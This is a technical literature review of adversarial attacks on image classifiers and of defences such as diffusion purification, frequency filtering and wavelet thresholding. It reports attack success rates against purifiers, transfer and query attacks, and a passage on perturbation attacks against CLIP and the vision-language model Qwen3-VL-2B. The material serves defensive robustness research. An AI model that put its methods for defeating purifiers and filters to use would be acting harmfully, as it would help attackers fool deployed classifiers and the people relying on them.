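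In the gradient formula, the last factor comes from the classifier and all the matrices come from the purifier. An attacker who follows this gradient is looking for an input that the denoiser itself will turn into a picture the classifier mislabels. The attacker changes only the image, not the purifier's weights. This changes the network's noise estimate in the first step, and so the input to every later step.

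Kassis and colleagues present this as a theorem. It establishes what the gradient optimises, but experiments are needed to test whether the optimisation succeeds. They found errors in earlier attack programs. In some, rounding made the network run at slightly different diffusion times in the forward and backward calculations. Others ignored some of the ways the incoming image influences a guided purifier, which repeatedly pulls its output back towards that image.

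An earlier attack that also tried to compute exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62.11%. The corrected program reduced it to 48.05% with 10 optimisation steps, where previous work had used up to 100. Plain AutoAttack with correct gradients did about as well against DiffPure as two attacks designed for purifiers, which supports the view that ordinary gradients are enough to steer the purifier's output.

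An evaluation that leaves out part of the gradient can greatly overstate a purifier's robustness, as happened with MimicDiffusion. This purifier generates a new image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only for guidance. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell to 2.73% when Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the gradient and allowed for randomness.

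### One purification or a vote

Because the purifier adds fresh noise each time, the same image can get different labels on different runs. Most earlier tests purified the finished adversarial image only once. If an image gets a wrong label in 20% of purifications, the attack will usually fail in a single test, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

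Kassis and colleagues therefore purified the image ten times at every attack step and counted any wrong label as a successful attack. This test is realistic for a spam filter, where an attacker needs only one message to get through. It is also severe, because a 100-step attack includes up to 1,000 purifications. They measured clean accuracy with a single purification, so some of the drop in accuracy under this test may come from random errors that would also affect clean images.

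The defender can remove most of these errors by purifying the image several times and returning the most common label. In the example above, a majority vote over 11 independent purifications would be wrong about 1% of the time. Once the attacker has made most purifications fail, however, voting makes the wrong answer more likely.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for DiffPure and GDMP, a guided purifier, each with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier. AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

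| Test | DiffPure (%) | GDMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, one purification | 89.06 | 91.80 |
| AutoAttack, one error in 10 purifications is enough | 17.19 | 7.03 |
| AutoAttack, majority of 10 | 39.45 | 16.80 |
| AutoAttack, majority of 128 | 47.72 | 32.81 |
| Low-frequency attack, majority of 128 | 3.13 | 0.39 |

Voting more than doubled DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack, and using more copies raised it further. Voting is practical for small images. On an A100 graphics card, purifying one CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds for a single copy, 6.54 seconds for 10 copies and 26.53 seconds for 128. For ImageNet, even 8 copies took about 25 seconds, and the majority vote's accuracy under AutoAttack was only about 30% to 33%.

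### Low-frequency changes that survive the vote

*DiffBreak* introduces the attack in the last row of the table. The attack produces smooth changes by blending each pixel with its neighbours, and the attacker optimises the blending separately for every part of the picture. The result is kept close to the original as measured by LPIPS, a perceptual measure that compares the features a neural network extracts from two images.

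Smooth changes survive because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and mostly cancels out in an average. Over a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, the ImageNet noise of 66 brightness steps shifts the average by only about 66/16, or 4 steps. If the attacker brightens the whole patch by 8 steps, the change in the average still stands out. If the attacker raises half the pixels by 8 steps and lowers the other half by as much, the average doesn't change, and the pattern is lost among much larger random differences. The denoiser relies on such averages to reconstruct the picture, so it keeps the brighter patch. Each repetition draws different noise but leaves the average almost the same, so most of the votes go wrong together.

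On ImageNet, the low-frequency attack reduced DiffPure's majority accuracy to 0.00% with all three classifiers, and GDMP's to at most 0.39%. Adversarial training didn't help on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained classifier scored 0.78% on images purified by DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images per dataset, but the difference from the AutoAttack results is far too large to be due to chance.

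It is less certain how much of that gap is due to frequency. AutoAttack could change each pixel only up to a fixed limit, while the new attack was limited by LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, and could change some pixels much more. Kassis and colleagues count this as an advantage of smooth changes, because people tolerate larger changes of that kind. But the attacks differ in both budget and domain, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects the way Sharma and colleagues did by giving each frequency band the same number of coefficients.

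This attack is white-box, which is its most important limitation for a black-box attacker. The attacker needs the classifier, the purifier and exact gradients through both, which are averaged over 128 random purifications on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers might rely on private random dynamics that the attacker cannot differentiate, provided these do more than hide the gradient.

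### Purifying by optimisation

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, accept that DiffPure fails under this attack and propose a purifier that works differently. Instead of following one path from noise back to an image, it adjusts the incoming image repeatedly. In each round it noises the current image once strongly and once weakly, and denoises both versions. The strongly noised version gives a coarse picture $u_c$, with less of the perturbation but also less detail. The weakly noised version gives a fine picture $u_f$. The purifier then moves the image towards

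$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

The target is the coarse picture when $\gamma = 0$ and the fine picture when $\gamma = 1$. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between them. In tests with pixel-limited attacks on CIFAR-10, $\gamma = 1.5$ worked well, while $\gamma = 3$ lowered robust accuracy from about 87% to 56%.

They tested the new defence against the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* on CIFAR-10. It scored 90.10%, and their earlier method, AAOpt, scored 85.41%. Two standard purifiers, DiffPure and a one-step denoiser, both scored 0.0%.

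The gap between this result and those of the standard purifiers is large, but the test used only 64 images in each of three trials, because the attack takes so much computation. One image in a trial counts for 1.6 points, so the lead over AAOpt means little. The version tested, TARO-2-AA, also includes a model of adversarial perturbations trained on generated attacks, and its designers report no result for the basic version under the low-frequency attack. The result therefore doesn't show that a purifier trained only on clean images can cover every domain, as the original argument claimed.

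The attacker's gradient made a large difference to the basic version, whose robust accuracy was 88.27% under PGD with an approximate gradient and 71.09% under AutoAttack with the full optimisation included. TARO-2-AA stayed at about 87% in both tests. Given the collapse of MimicDiffusion, an independent test would still add a good deal to the evidence.

### Transfer attacks on purifiers

Wesego and Rooshenas also tested whether the attack transfers between purifiers. They crafted low-frequency adversarial images against DiffPure, which mislabelled all of them, and sent the same images to the other two purifiers. TARO-2-AA classified 94.7% correctly and AAOpt 93.2%. Low-frequency perturbations that defeat one purifier may therefore not defeat another, even when both use the same diffusion model.

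*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), a larger study, found much more transfer among purifiers. The researchers put different cleaning steps in front of the same ResNet-50 and limited pixel changes to 4/255. They used 500 ImageNet pictures that the network classifies correctly without cleaning. The attacker never queried the target, and instead ran PGD on the classifier alone or with a substitute cleaning step in front, such as a mean filter or DDIM, a diffusion purifier shortened to three denoising steps.

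| Target's cleaning step | Errors without attack (%) | PGD on classifier alone (%) | PGD through mean filter (%) | PGD through DDIM purifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| SSNI (noise adjusted to each image) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

DiffPure stopped almost all PGD attacks when the attacker had not prepared for purification. Their success rate was 6.0%, barely above the 4.8% of images that the classifier mislabels after purification alone. Preparing the attack with a mean filter hardly raised the success rate. Preparing it with another diffusion purifier raised the rate to 63.6%, and the resulting perturbations also got past JPEG compression.

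The attack is ordinary PGD on pixels, averaged over five random purifications, and doesn't target a particular frequency band. Wang and colleagues also transferred images from DiffBreak, limited to the same average LPIPS distance of 0.0258, which succeeded against DiffPure 53.0% of the time. That distance is about half the limit in the original DiffBreak experiments, so the larger budget probably contributed to the near-zero accuracies there. At equal perceptual distance, optimising through a similar purifier was enough to get past DiffPure, much as Sitawarin and colleagues found for JPEG and resizing.

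Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that different purifiers leave similar parts of an image open to change. They added random noise to images and recorded where the purified output still depended on it. The resulting maps had positive similarity for every pair of cleaning steps, including filters, JPEG and diffusion purifiers. Strong purifiers left fewer sensitive pixels, so a perturbation optimised through one of them tended to fall where weaker cleaning steps would also preserve it.

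These success rates are upper estimates for a black-box attacker, because the substitute and the target contained exactly the same classifier. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the purifier's effect. When they tested different classifiers with the same pixel limit and no purifier, PGD images crafted on the ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time on average, and the best of seven attacks reached 14.3%. An attacker who knows that the target uses a diffusion purifier but must guess the classifier would probably succeed far less than 63.6% of the time at this perturbation size.

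### Query attacks on purifiers

When Kang and colleagues tested purification on CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 8/255, they included two query attacks, SPSA (a score-based attack much like NES) and the square attack.

| Attack | DiffPure: robust accuracy (%) | DDPM purifier: robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 89.02 | 87.50 |
| SPSA | 83.37 | 81.29 |
| Square attack | 82.81 | 81.68 |
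| DiffAttack (white-box) | 46.88 | 54.69 |

The query attacks lowered the defended systems' accuracy by only about six points, while the white-box attack lowered DiffPure's by 42. The white-box attack found adversarial examples within the same pixel limit, so the query attacks mostly missed examples that exist. One likely reason is that the purifier's randomness disturbs the attacker's measurements, just as adding noise to every query does.

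Time also limits a query attacker. Kassis and colleagues measured 5.29 seconds for one purification, so 10,000 queries sent one after another would take nearly 15 hours for a single CIFAR-10 image. White-box attackers can do their calculations offline on as many machines as they can afford.

These results date from 2023 and give little evidence about a query attacker who prepares for a purifier. SPSA normally draws directions that are independent from pixel to pixel, and the purifier should remove most of such a step. Smooth directions should survive purification better, for the same reason that they survive a majority vote. The square attack's large uniform patches are the closest thing to smooth directions in Kang's test, and they did no better than SPSA. But the limit of 8/255 kept both attacks from making the larger smooth changes that the LPIPS limit allowed in *DiffBreak*.

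## Where in the spectrum the damaging changes lie

If harmful changes have to be in the high frequencies, a low-pass filter is a principled defence. If an attack can succeed in any band, the filter only determines which attacks remain. Studies of this question seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure three different things:

- where an attack puts its energy when it may use every frequency
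- which bands can hold a successful attack on their own
- which frequencies change a particular model's output the most

The answers can differ even for a simple model. Suppose a model reacts to only two waves, a slow one that lowers the margin by 3 per unit and a fast one that lowers it by 4. The smallest successful attack in L2 norm follows the gradient (3, 4), so 16/25, or 64%, of its energy is in the fast wave. If the margin is 5, this attack has size 1. An attack that uses only the slow wave needs size 5/3, or about 1.67. The model is more sensitive to the high frequency and the ordinary perturbation is mostly high-frequency, but a low-frequency attack still works.

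If a band holds a share $s$ of the squared gradient and the model is close to linear, an attack confined to that band must be $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as large as an unrestricted one to have the same effect. If a filter leaves only this band, the attacker therefore has to enlarge the perturbation by that factor.

### The energy of ordinary attacks

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on every test image and averaged the Fourier spectra of the successful perturbations. For a normally trained network, the energy was spread evenly over all frequencies, but for an adversarially trained one it was concentrated in the low frequencies, much as it is in photographs.

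A perturbation spread evenly across frequencies can look high-frequency when it is measured relative to the image, because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. Pei and colleagues measured the change in each amplitude as a percentage of the image's own amplitude and found that it grows with frequency, but the same perturbation could still be even in absolute terms. The percentage matters for denoising, which has to separate the perturbation from the picture, but it doesn't show how much each frequency contributes to the wrong label.

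The spectrum also depends on the attack. PGD with a pixel limit changes each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, which spreads energy to frequencies where the gradient has little. Yin and colleagues warn that no statistic of this kind describes all adversarial perturbations, since the attacker chooses how to construct them.

### How training shifts a model's sensitivity

Yin and colleagues added one Fourier wave at a time, of fixed L2 norm, to the test images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained Wide ResNet made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both made the network far more robust to high frequencies, but less robust to the very lowest. When the noise contained only the few lowest frequencies, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of either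 of the other two networks.

This agrees with Sharma's finding that adversarial training leaves a weakness in the low frequencies. A similar shift appears in networks trained to remove noise. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. They found that PGD perturbations against this classifier had less high-frequency content than those against an ordinary network.

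The waves in Yin's test were fairly strong. On ImageNet they had an L2 size of 15.7, an MSE of at least 0.0016, and some cut a ResNet-50's accuracy to below 30%. Some larger waves, with an L2 size of 24, cut it to below 10%. Yin and colleagues describe adding such a large wave as an attack that needs only one query, while an attack with the smaller waves needs more. The test measures the response to a fixed wave, but an attacker can combine many waves and choose their signs to suit the image, so a frequency that looks safe in this test may still be useful to an attacker.

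### Small images and large photographs

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies that matter in adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are not always high or always low. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a set of smaller photographs. On CIFAR-10, the model's output was most sensitive to the high-frequency parts of a PGD perturbation, and adversarial training shifted this sensitivity towards the low frequencies. On the other two datasets, the sensitivity was already in the low and middle frequencies before adversarial training.

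A further experiment confined PGD to one of the 64 frequencies of an 8 × 8 DCT block at a time. High-frequency attacks were more successful against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, while low-frequency attacks were more successful against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency but did not reverse the trend across frequencies.

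However, these attacks were not strictly confined to the selected frequency. They used a pixel limit, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that taking the sign after selecting a frequency leaks energy into others. An L2 version avoids this leak. The researchers used it to repeat their measurement of the model's reaction and saw the same pattern, but they don't report testing single-frequency attacks under the L2 limit.

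The difference between datasets could instead come from image size, because a four-pixel wavelength is an eighth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only a fifty-sixth of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Maiya and colleagues trained new networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and report that the difference remained, so the training images themselves seem to matter. They also randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

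Later work supports the dataset effect but adds other causes. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness (2023)* reports that both the low- and high-frequency parts of a perturbation do damage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while on TinyImageNet the low-frequency part does most of the damage. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) computed the Fourier transform of the gradient and found that a model's sensitivity also depends on its architecture and training method.

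### Removing one band from the perturbation

Experiments that blur the attacked image cannot fully establish which frequency bands cause the damage. Maiya and colleagues point out that the opposite experiment, removing the low frequencies, would also remove most of what identifies the object. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, avoided this problem by filtering only the perturbation.

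One study attacked a ResNet-152 on 10,000 ImageNet images with white-box PGD and split each perturbation into one coarse wavelet band and three bands of fine detail. It then deleted one or more bands and added the rest to the clean image. Accuracy without an attack was 79%.

| Part of the perturbation removed | Accuracy (%), pixel limit 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coarse band | 18 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
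| vertical detail | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| horizontal detail | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| diagonal detail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| everything except diagonal detail | 72 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Niu and colleagues found that removing any single band barely helped, although removing the coarse band helped most. When they removed all three detail bands together, the remaining coarse band was still a strong attack. Only the diagonal detail band was nearly harmless by itself.

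This tests an ideal filter, because a real defender has only the perturbed photograph and can't delete part of the perturbation without also changing the photograph itself. The test favours the attack in one respect, because PGD with a fixed pixel limit usually pushes an image far past the decision boundary, so it can lose a band and still succeed. But the attacker hadn't planned for the loss of any band, and optimising within the remaining bands would probably do more damage.

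### What counts as high frequency

Researchers also draw the line between low and high in very different places. The table applies their definitions to a 224 × 224 image.

| Transform and low part | Share of coefficients | Shortest wave included |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image DCT, ratio 1/8 | 1.6% | repeats every 16 pixels |
| One-level wavelet transform, coarse band | 25% | repeats about every 4 pixels |
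| 8 × 8 block DCT, frequencies 0 to 32 | 52% | repeats every 2.3 pixels |

The first row is the band that Guo, Frank and Weinberger used most, the second is Niu's and the third is Maiya's. In the standard zigzag numbering of a DCT block, the highest-frequency purely horizontal wave is number 28, so Maiya's low half includes it. A perturbation made from that wave would be low-frequency by Maiya's definition, but JPEG would probably delete it.

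This also explains why Yin's and Maiya's ImageNet results seem to conflict even though they are compatible. Yin's ImageNet heat map shows only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, so its fastest horizontal and vertical waves repeat about every seven pixels. Sensitivity near the edge of that map looks high-frequency, but nearly all of it would fall in Maiya's low half.

Block transforms make the distinction even less clear. *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* (Zheng, 2020) illustrates that raising the lowest coefficient of an 8 × 8 block brightens all 64 pixels equally. If an attacker does this to every other block, the change uses only the lowest block frequency but creates a sharp edge every eight pixels. A whole-image DCT needs many high-frequency waves to represent those edges, and a wavelet transform puts them partly in its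 detail bands.

### An attack based on wavelet packets

A standard wavelet transform splits only the coarse band again at each level, but a wavelet packet transform splits every band, so three levels give eight bands of equal width. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses the packet transform to compare clean images with FGSM and PGD images on three datasets and four convolutional networks. For each band, it reports the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked coefficients, where a lower value means a larger change relative to the image.

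In their abstract, they report significant perturbations in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, but in their conclusion they write the reverse, that most perturbations are in the low-frequency components of high-frequency bands. The numbers fit the conclusion better, but the band labels are easy to misread. The attack below uses three bands, called aaa, daa and dad, where each letter records a split, *a* for the low-pass half and *d* for the high-pass half. The daa band contains the highest frequencies of all, although its label suggests the low-frequency part of a high-frequency band.

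The Haar wavelet shows why. The fastest-changing row of pixels alternates between +1 and −1. Its detail coefficients, $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, all equal $\sqrt2$, and the next low-pass step keeps them because they are constant. Every high-pass split reverses the order of the frequencies like this. From slowest to fastest, the eight bands are aaa, aad, add, ada, dda, ddd, dad and daa, and their average similarities are 0.9996, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.77, 0.69 and 0.65.

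The relative change grows with frequency, as it did in Pei's measurements. If the perturbation is unrelated to the image, these similarities imply that its size is about 3% of the image's own content in the lowest-frequency band and 118% in the highest. A perturbation with equal energy in every band would produce this kind of pattern.

The bands also reflect frequency in only one direction. In the journal version, *A frequency-driven black box adversarial attack method*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain that they lay the pixels end to end, row by row, before applying the transform. Rows that alternate between light and dark then form a slow wave, because the brightness changes only once per row. The slowest band therefore contains fine vertical detail that a two-dimensional low-pass filter would remove.

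The resulting black-box attack is a variant of SimBA. At each step, the attacker changes 15 randomly chosen coefficients in one of the three bands, rather than a single pixel or cosine wave, and favours bands that have already worked well. All the tests were untargeted.

| Dataset and network | Success rate (%) | Average queries | Median queries | Average L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 94.8 | 220 | 176 | 2.27 |
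| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.5 | 235 | 180 | 2.35 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 100 | 80 | 54 | 1.23 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 99.5 | 381 | 183 | 12.53 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.2 | 426 | 184 | 12.85 |

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, SimBA in its low-frequency DCT form succeeded on 98.4% of images with an average of 560 queries. Its perturbations had an L2 size of 4.65, so the new attack uses about a quarter fewer queries but makes a change almost three times as large. A larger step would probably have reduced SimBA's queries too, so the comparison doesn't show that the choice of bands made the attack more efficient.

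The tests with fewer bands are more informative. They used the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50.

| Bands the attacker may use | Success rate (%) | Average queries | Average L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| slowest (aaa) | 95.5 | 182 | 1.79 |
| second fastest (dad) | 82.2 | 219 | 1.94 |
| fastest (daa) | 63.7 | 263 | 2.20 |
| all three | 99.5 | 235 | 2.35 |

FGSM and PGD change the lowest-frequency band least relative to the image, yet it is the best single band for this query attack. An attacker who chose the band where ordinary perturbations stand out most would have picked the worst of the three. Zhang and colleagues report no tests with a cleaning step, so it is unknown how many of the query attack's perturbations would survive one.

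### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of the networks above are convolutional, whereas transformers cut the image into patches and compare them with one another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied low-pass filters of increasing width to clean and attacked images. With a narrow filter, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were about equally accurate on both, so the low-frequency part of the perturbation did little damage. ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies. This matches Amerehi and Healy's finding that perturbations against two of these transformers were less concentrated in high frequencies than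 those against a ResNet-50.

By contrast, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss gradients of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, extend well into the middle and high frequencies. Attacks confined to low frequencies needed a pixel limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255, and they produced visible waves. Being a transformer therefore doesn't determine which frequencies a model is vulnerable to. The studies also used different images, training and cut-offs, so it isn't clear which of these accounts for the difference.

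*Same Answer, Different Representations (2026)* reports that low-frequency and high-frequency attacks had almost the same success rate on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. PGD with a pixel limit of 8/255 succeeded on 79.0% of 400 images when confined to low frequencies, 82.3% when confined to high frequencies and 81.3% without restriction. The spectra of the finished low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations were well separated. Random noise in either band also changed about half the answers, so some of this vulnerability may reflect general instability.

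A model's sensitivity to noise can also peak at particular frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models (2025)* compares noise of equal strength at different frequencies and reports that accuracy falls most at the frequencies where the model is best at detecting faint patterns.

### Consequences for a fixed filter

A low-pass filter can still force an attacker to make much larger changes, but how much it helps may depend on the model. For CLIP, Nie's result suggests that removing the higher frequencies could force an attacker to use pixel changes eight times as large. For the ResNet-50 in the white-box tests of Guo, Frank and Weinberger, restricting the attacker to the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies made the perturbation only about 1.6 times as large in L2 norm. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the restriction made almost no difference at the limit tested.

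An attack may keep much of its effect even if the attacker ignores the filter. As Chen and colleagues widened their filter, the accuracy of convolutional networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Filters narrower than the best width removed too much of the picture, and wider ones let through too much of the perturbation. The best width differed between datasets.

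Retraining the classifier on filtered images recovers some clean accuracy, but it makes the network depend more on the frequencies that remain. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 behind a filter that kept only waves about ten pixels long or longer. It scored 70.8% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary network. The filter raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 49.0%, but lowered it in simulated fog, which is mostly low-frequency, from 57.2% to 40.3%. Such a large drop suggests that the filter made the network more vulnerable to low-frequency changes, although fog is not an attack.

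A defender can instead treat every band. Niu and colleagues built a network that compresses the coarse and fine bands differently. Under PGD with a pixel limit of 8/255, accuracy was 53.7% with their network and 27.1% with JPEG. On clean images, however, their network's accuracy was 70%, five points lower than JPEG's. Leaving the coarse band untreated lowered accuracy under attack by 15.7 points, and leaving the three fine bands untreated lowered it by 23 points.

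Another option is to filter out the high frequencies and train the classifier against attacks in the low ones. Maiya and colleagues tested this kind of training without the filter. Networks trained against perturbations in one frequency band resisted later attacks in that band well. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, giving more weight to low frequencies during training generally increased robustness to PGD but lowered accuracy on clean images.

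## Whether a different transform in the defence stops the attack

A defender can split the image into coefficients with a different transform from the attacker's. A few strong changes to wavelet coefficients may then become many weak changes to DCT coefficients, and thresholding deletes weak changes. Whether this happens depends on the two transforms and the image.

### One change in two transforms

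Suppose an attack adds 0.2 to the Haar coefficient $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ of a row of four pixels, all at 0.5. The pixels change by (0.141, −0.141, 0, 0), and the DCT coefficients change by 0, 0.054, 0.141 and 0.131. The energy of the change is 0.04 in both transforms, but the DCT spreads it over three coefficients. Hard thresholding at 0.15 therefore deletes the whole change if the defender uses the DCT, but keeps it with the Haar transform.

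Now make the same change to the row 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, which has a sharp edge after the first pixel.

| Transform | Coefficients before the attack | Coefficients after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Haar | 0.7, 0.3, 0.424, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.624, 0 |
| DCT | 0.7, 0.392, 0.3, 0.162 | 0.7, 0.446, 0.441, 0.293 |

This time both transforms keep the change. The edge has already raised every DCT coefficient above 0.15, so thresholding in the DCT deletes nothing. Subtracting 0.2 instead works even better against the DCT. The last coefficient falls from 0.162 to 0.032, thresholding sets it to zero, and the cleaned row moves by 0.222, more than the attacker's 0.2.

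The result also depends on which pattern the attacker changes. On the flat row, broad patterns survive a change of transform much better than fine ones:

| Coefficient raised by 0.2 | Changes in the other transform | Energy left after thresholding at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Haar: left half against right half | 0, 0.185, 0, −0.077 | 85% |
| Haar: first pixel against second | 0, 0.054, 0.141, 0.131 | 0% |
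| DCT: slowest wave | 0, 0.185, 0.054, 0.054 | 85% |
| DCT: fastest wave | 0, −0.077, 0.131, 0.131 | 0% |

### How far one transform spreads another's patterns

Suppose the attacker's transform contains a pattern $p$ of length 1 and the defender's contains a pattern $q$ of length 1. Changing the attacker's coefficient by $a$ changes the defender's by $a\,(p \cdot q)$. If $\alpha$ is the largest overlap $|p \cdot q|$ between any two patterns, and the attacker changes $k$ coefficients with a total L2 size of $\|\delta\|_2$, no coefficient of the defender's can change by more than

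$$\alpha \sqrt{k}\, \|\delta\|_2 .$$

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) prove this bound in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* and build a defence on it. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ is there because, in the worst case, all $k$ changes add up in the same coefficient. If the bound is below the threshold, thresholding removes the whole perturbation wherever the picture's own coefficients are close to zero.

The overlap varies greatly, even between transforms with similar names. The finest diagonal Haar pattern covers four pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, its overlap with any wave of the whole-image DCT is at most 0.018. An attacker could move those four pixels by half the brightness range without moving any DCT coefficient by more than 0.018. In the 8 × 8 blocks that JPEG uses, the same pattern can have an overlap of 0.41 with a DCT wave, so JPEG spreads it much less than the whole-image DCT does.

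Broad patterns overlap far more. The Haar transform and the DCT share one pattern exactly, the average brightness, so $\alpha$ is 1 unless the attacker avoids that pattern. The coarse band of a three-level wavelet transform mainly contains waves that repeat every 16 pixels or more. Guo, Frank and Weinberger used this band most often, so a wavelet denoiser that keeps it should let most of their low-frequency perturbation through, even though the perturbation is built from cosine waves.

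### The denoising tests on a wavelet attack

Cai and colleagues tested defences based on different transforms against their score-based wavelet attack on Inception-v3, which used db45, a wavelet with a filter 90 values long. Each defence transformed the attacked image with Haar wavelets, db45 wavelets or the DCT, set the small coefficients to zero, and transformed it back. They used only images that the attack had caused the network to mislabel, and measured how often cleaning restored the correct label.

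| Attack and cleaning transform | Threshold 0.05 (%) | 0.10 (%) | 0.15 (%) | 0.20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wavelet coefficients, Haar | 74 | 75 | 76 | 75 |
| All wavelet coefficients, db45 | 74 | 72 | 71 | 63 |
| All wavelet coefficients, DCT | 72 | 79 | 75 | 67 |
| Large coefficients only, Haar | 75 | 72 | 78 | 76 |
| Large coefficients only, db45 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 63 |
| Large coefficients only, DCT | 62 | 74 | 68 | 58 |

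Cai and colleagues conclude that the attacker's wavelet is a poor choice for the defence, and that a different transform with a small threshold works best. Their peak recovery rates support this. Against the attack on all coefficients, recovery peaked at 79% with the DCT, 76% with Haar and 74% with db45. Against the attack on large coefficients, the peaks were 78% with Haar, 74% with the DCT and 71% with db45.

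These peaks differ only slightly, and each is the best of four results, one per threshold, picked after seeing them all. Cai and colleagues don't state how many images they cleaned. If they cleaned every successful attack from their 1,000 test images, chance could move each figure by about three points either way.

At the same threshold, the two mismatched transforms performed differently relative to db45, so mismatch alone doesn't explain the results. Haar matched or beat db45 in all eight comparisons. The DCT did worse than db45 in four of the eight, including three of the four against the attack on large coefficients, where its recovery fell to 58% at the highest threshold.

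The damage each transform does to the picture may explain more than its mismatch with the attack. A higher threshold removes at least as much of the perturbation, so recovery with db45 probably fell from 74% to 63% because cleaning removed too much of the photograph. Thresholding Haar coefficients preserves sharp edges, while thresholding a whole-image DCT can blur them or add ripples around them. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with an attack built from Haar wavelets. If Haar cleaning still worked best, mismatch would not be the reason. Accuracy on clean images after each kind of cleaning would also help, but the tests don't include it.

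The most consistent difference is evidence against the claim. When the attacker changed only large wavelet coefficients, recovery with the DCT was 5 to 10 points lower at every threshold, while recovery with Haar barely changed on average. This resembles the example of the four-pixel row with the edge, where the picture's own DCT coefficients lifted the change above the threshold. An attack that targets strong features of the photograph may also survive other transforms better, though the two attacks succeeded on somewhat different images.

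The matched filter's 74% label recovery is also surprisingly high. The attack's changes to single coefficients are far above any of these thresholds, so most of the perturbation should survive db45 cleaning. One likely reason is that the attack apparently stops at the first wrong label, which makes it easy to undo. The attacker also queried the undefended network and never saw a cleaned image.

The matched filter was also only an approximate match. Because db45 is a long filter, the transform extends the image beyond its edges and turns 268,203 pixel values into 676,353 coefficients. These coefficients depend on one another, so if an attacker changes one, rebuilds the image and transforms it again, the change may be spread over several. Cai and colleagues also ran the attack with a periodic extension, which adds no coefficients. This version succeeded on 95% of images, with an average L2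 perturbation size of 21.0, but they didn't include it in the denoising tests.

Even the best cleaning did not stop the attacker completely. DCT cleaning at 0.10 would cut the success rate of the attack on all coefficients from 92% to about 19%, and db45 cleaning at 0.05 to about 24%.

### Pixel attacks and matched attacks

Other researchers have compared how well different cleaning transforms stop attacks built directly on pixels. Nayak and colleagues replaced the wavelet filter in their defence with a Fourier low-pass filter, tuned in the same way. On AlexNet, the wavelet version had 16% to 24% better robust accuracy. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) reports that wavelet denoising worked better than a block DCT against well-known attacks of the time.

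These results favour wavelets for cleaning images, but they provide little evidence about whether a defence works better when its transform differs from the attack's, because neither wavelets nor cosine waves match an attack on pixels. When Nayak and colleagues changed the transform, they also changed the rule for keeping coefficients, from keeping the largest details in each image to keeping a fixed low band.

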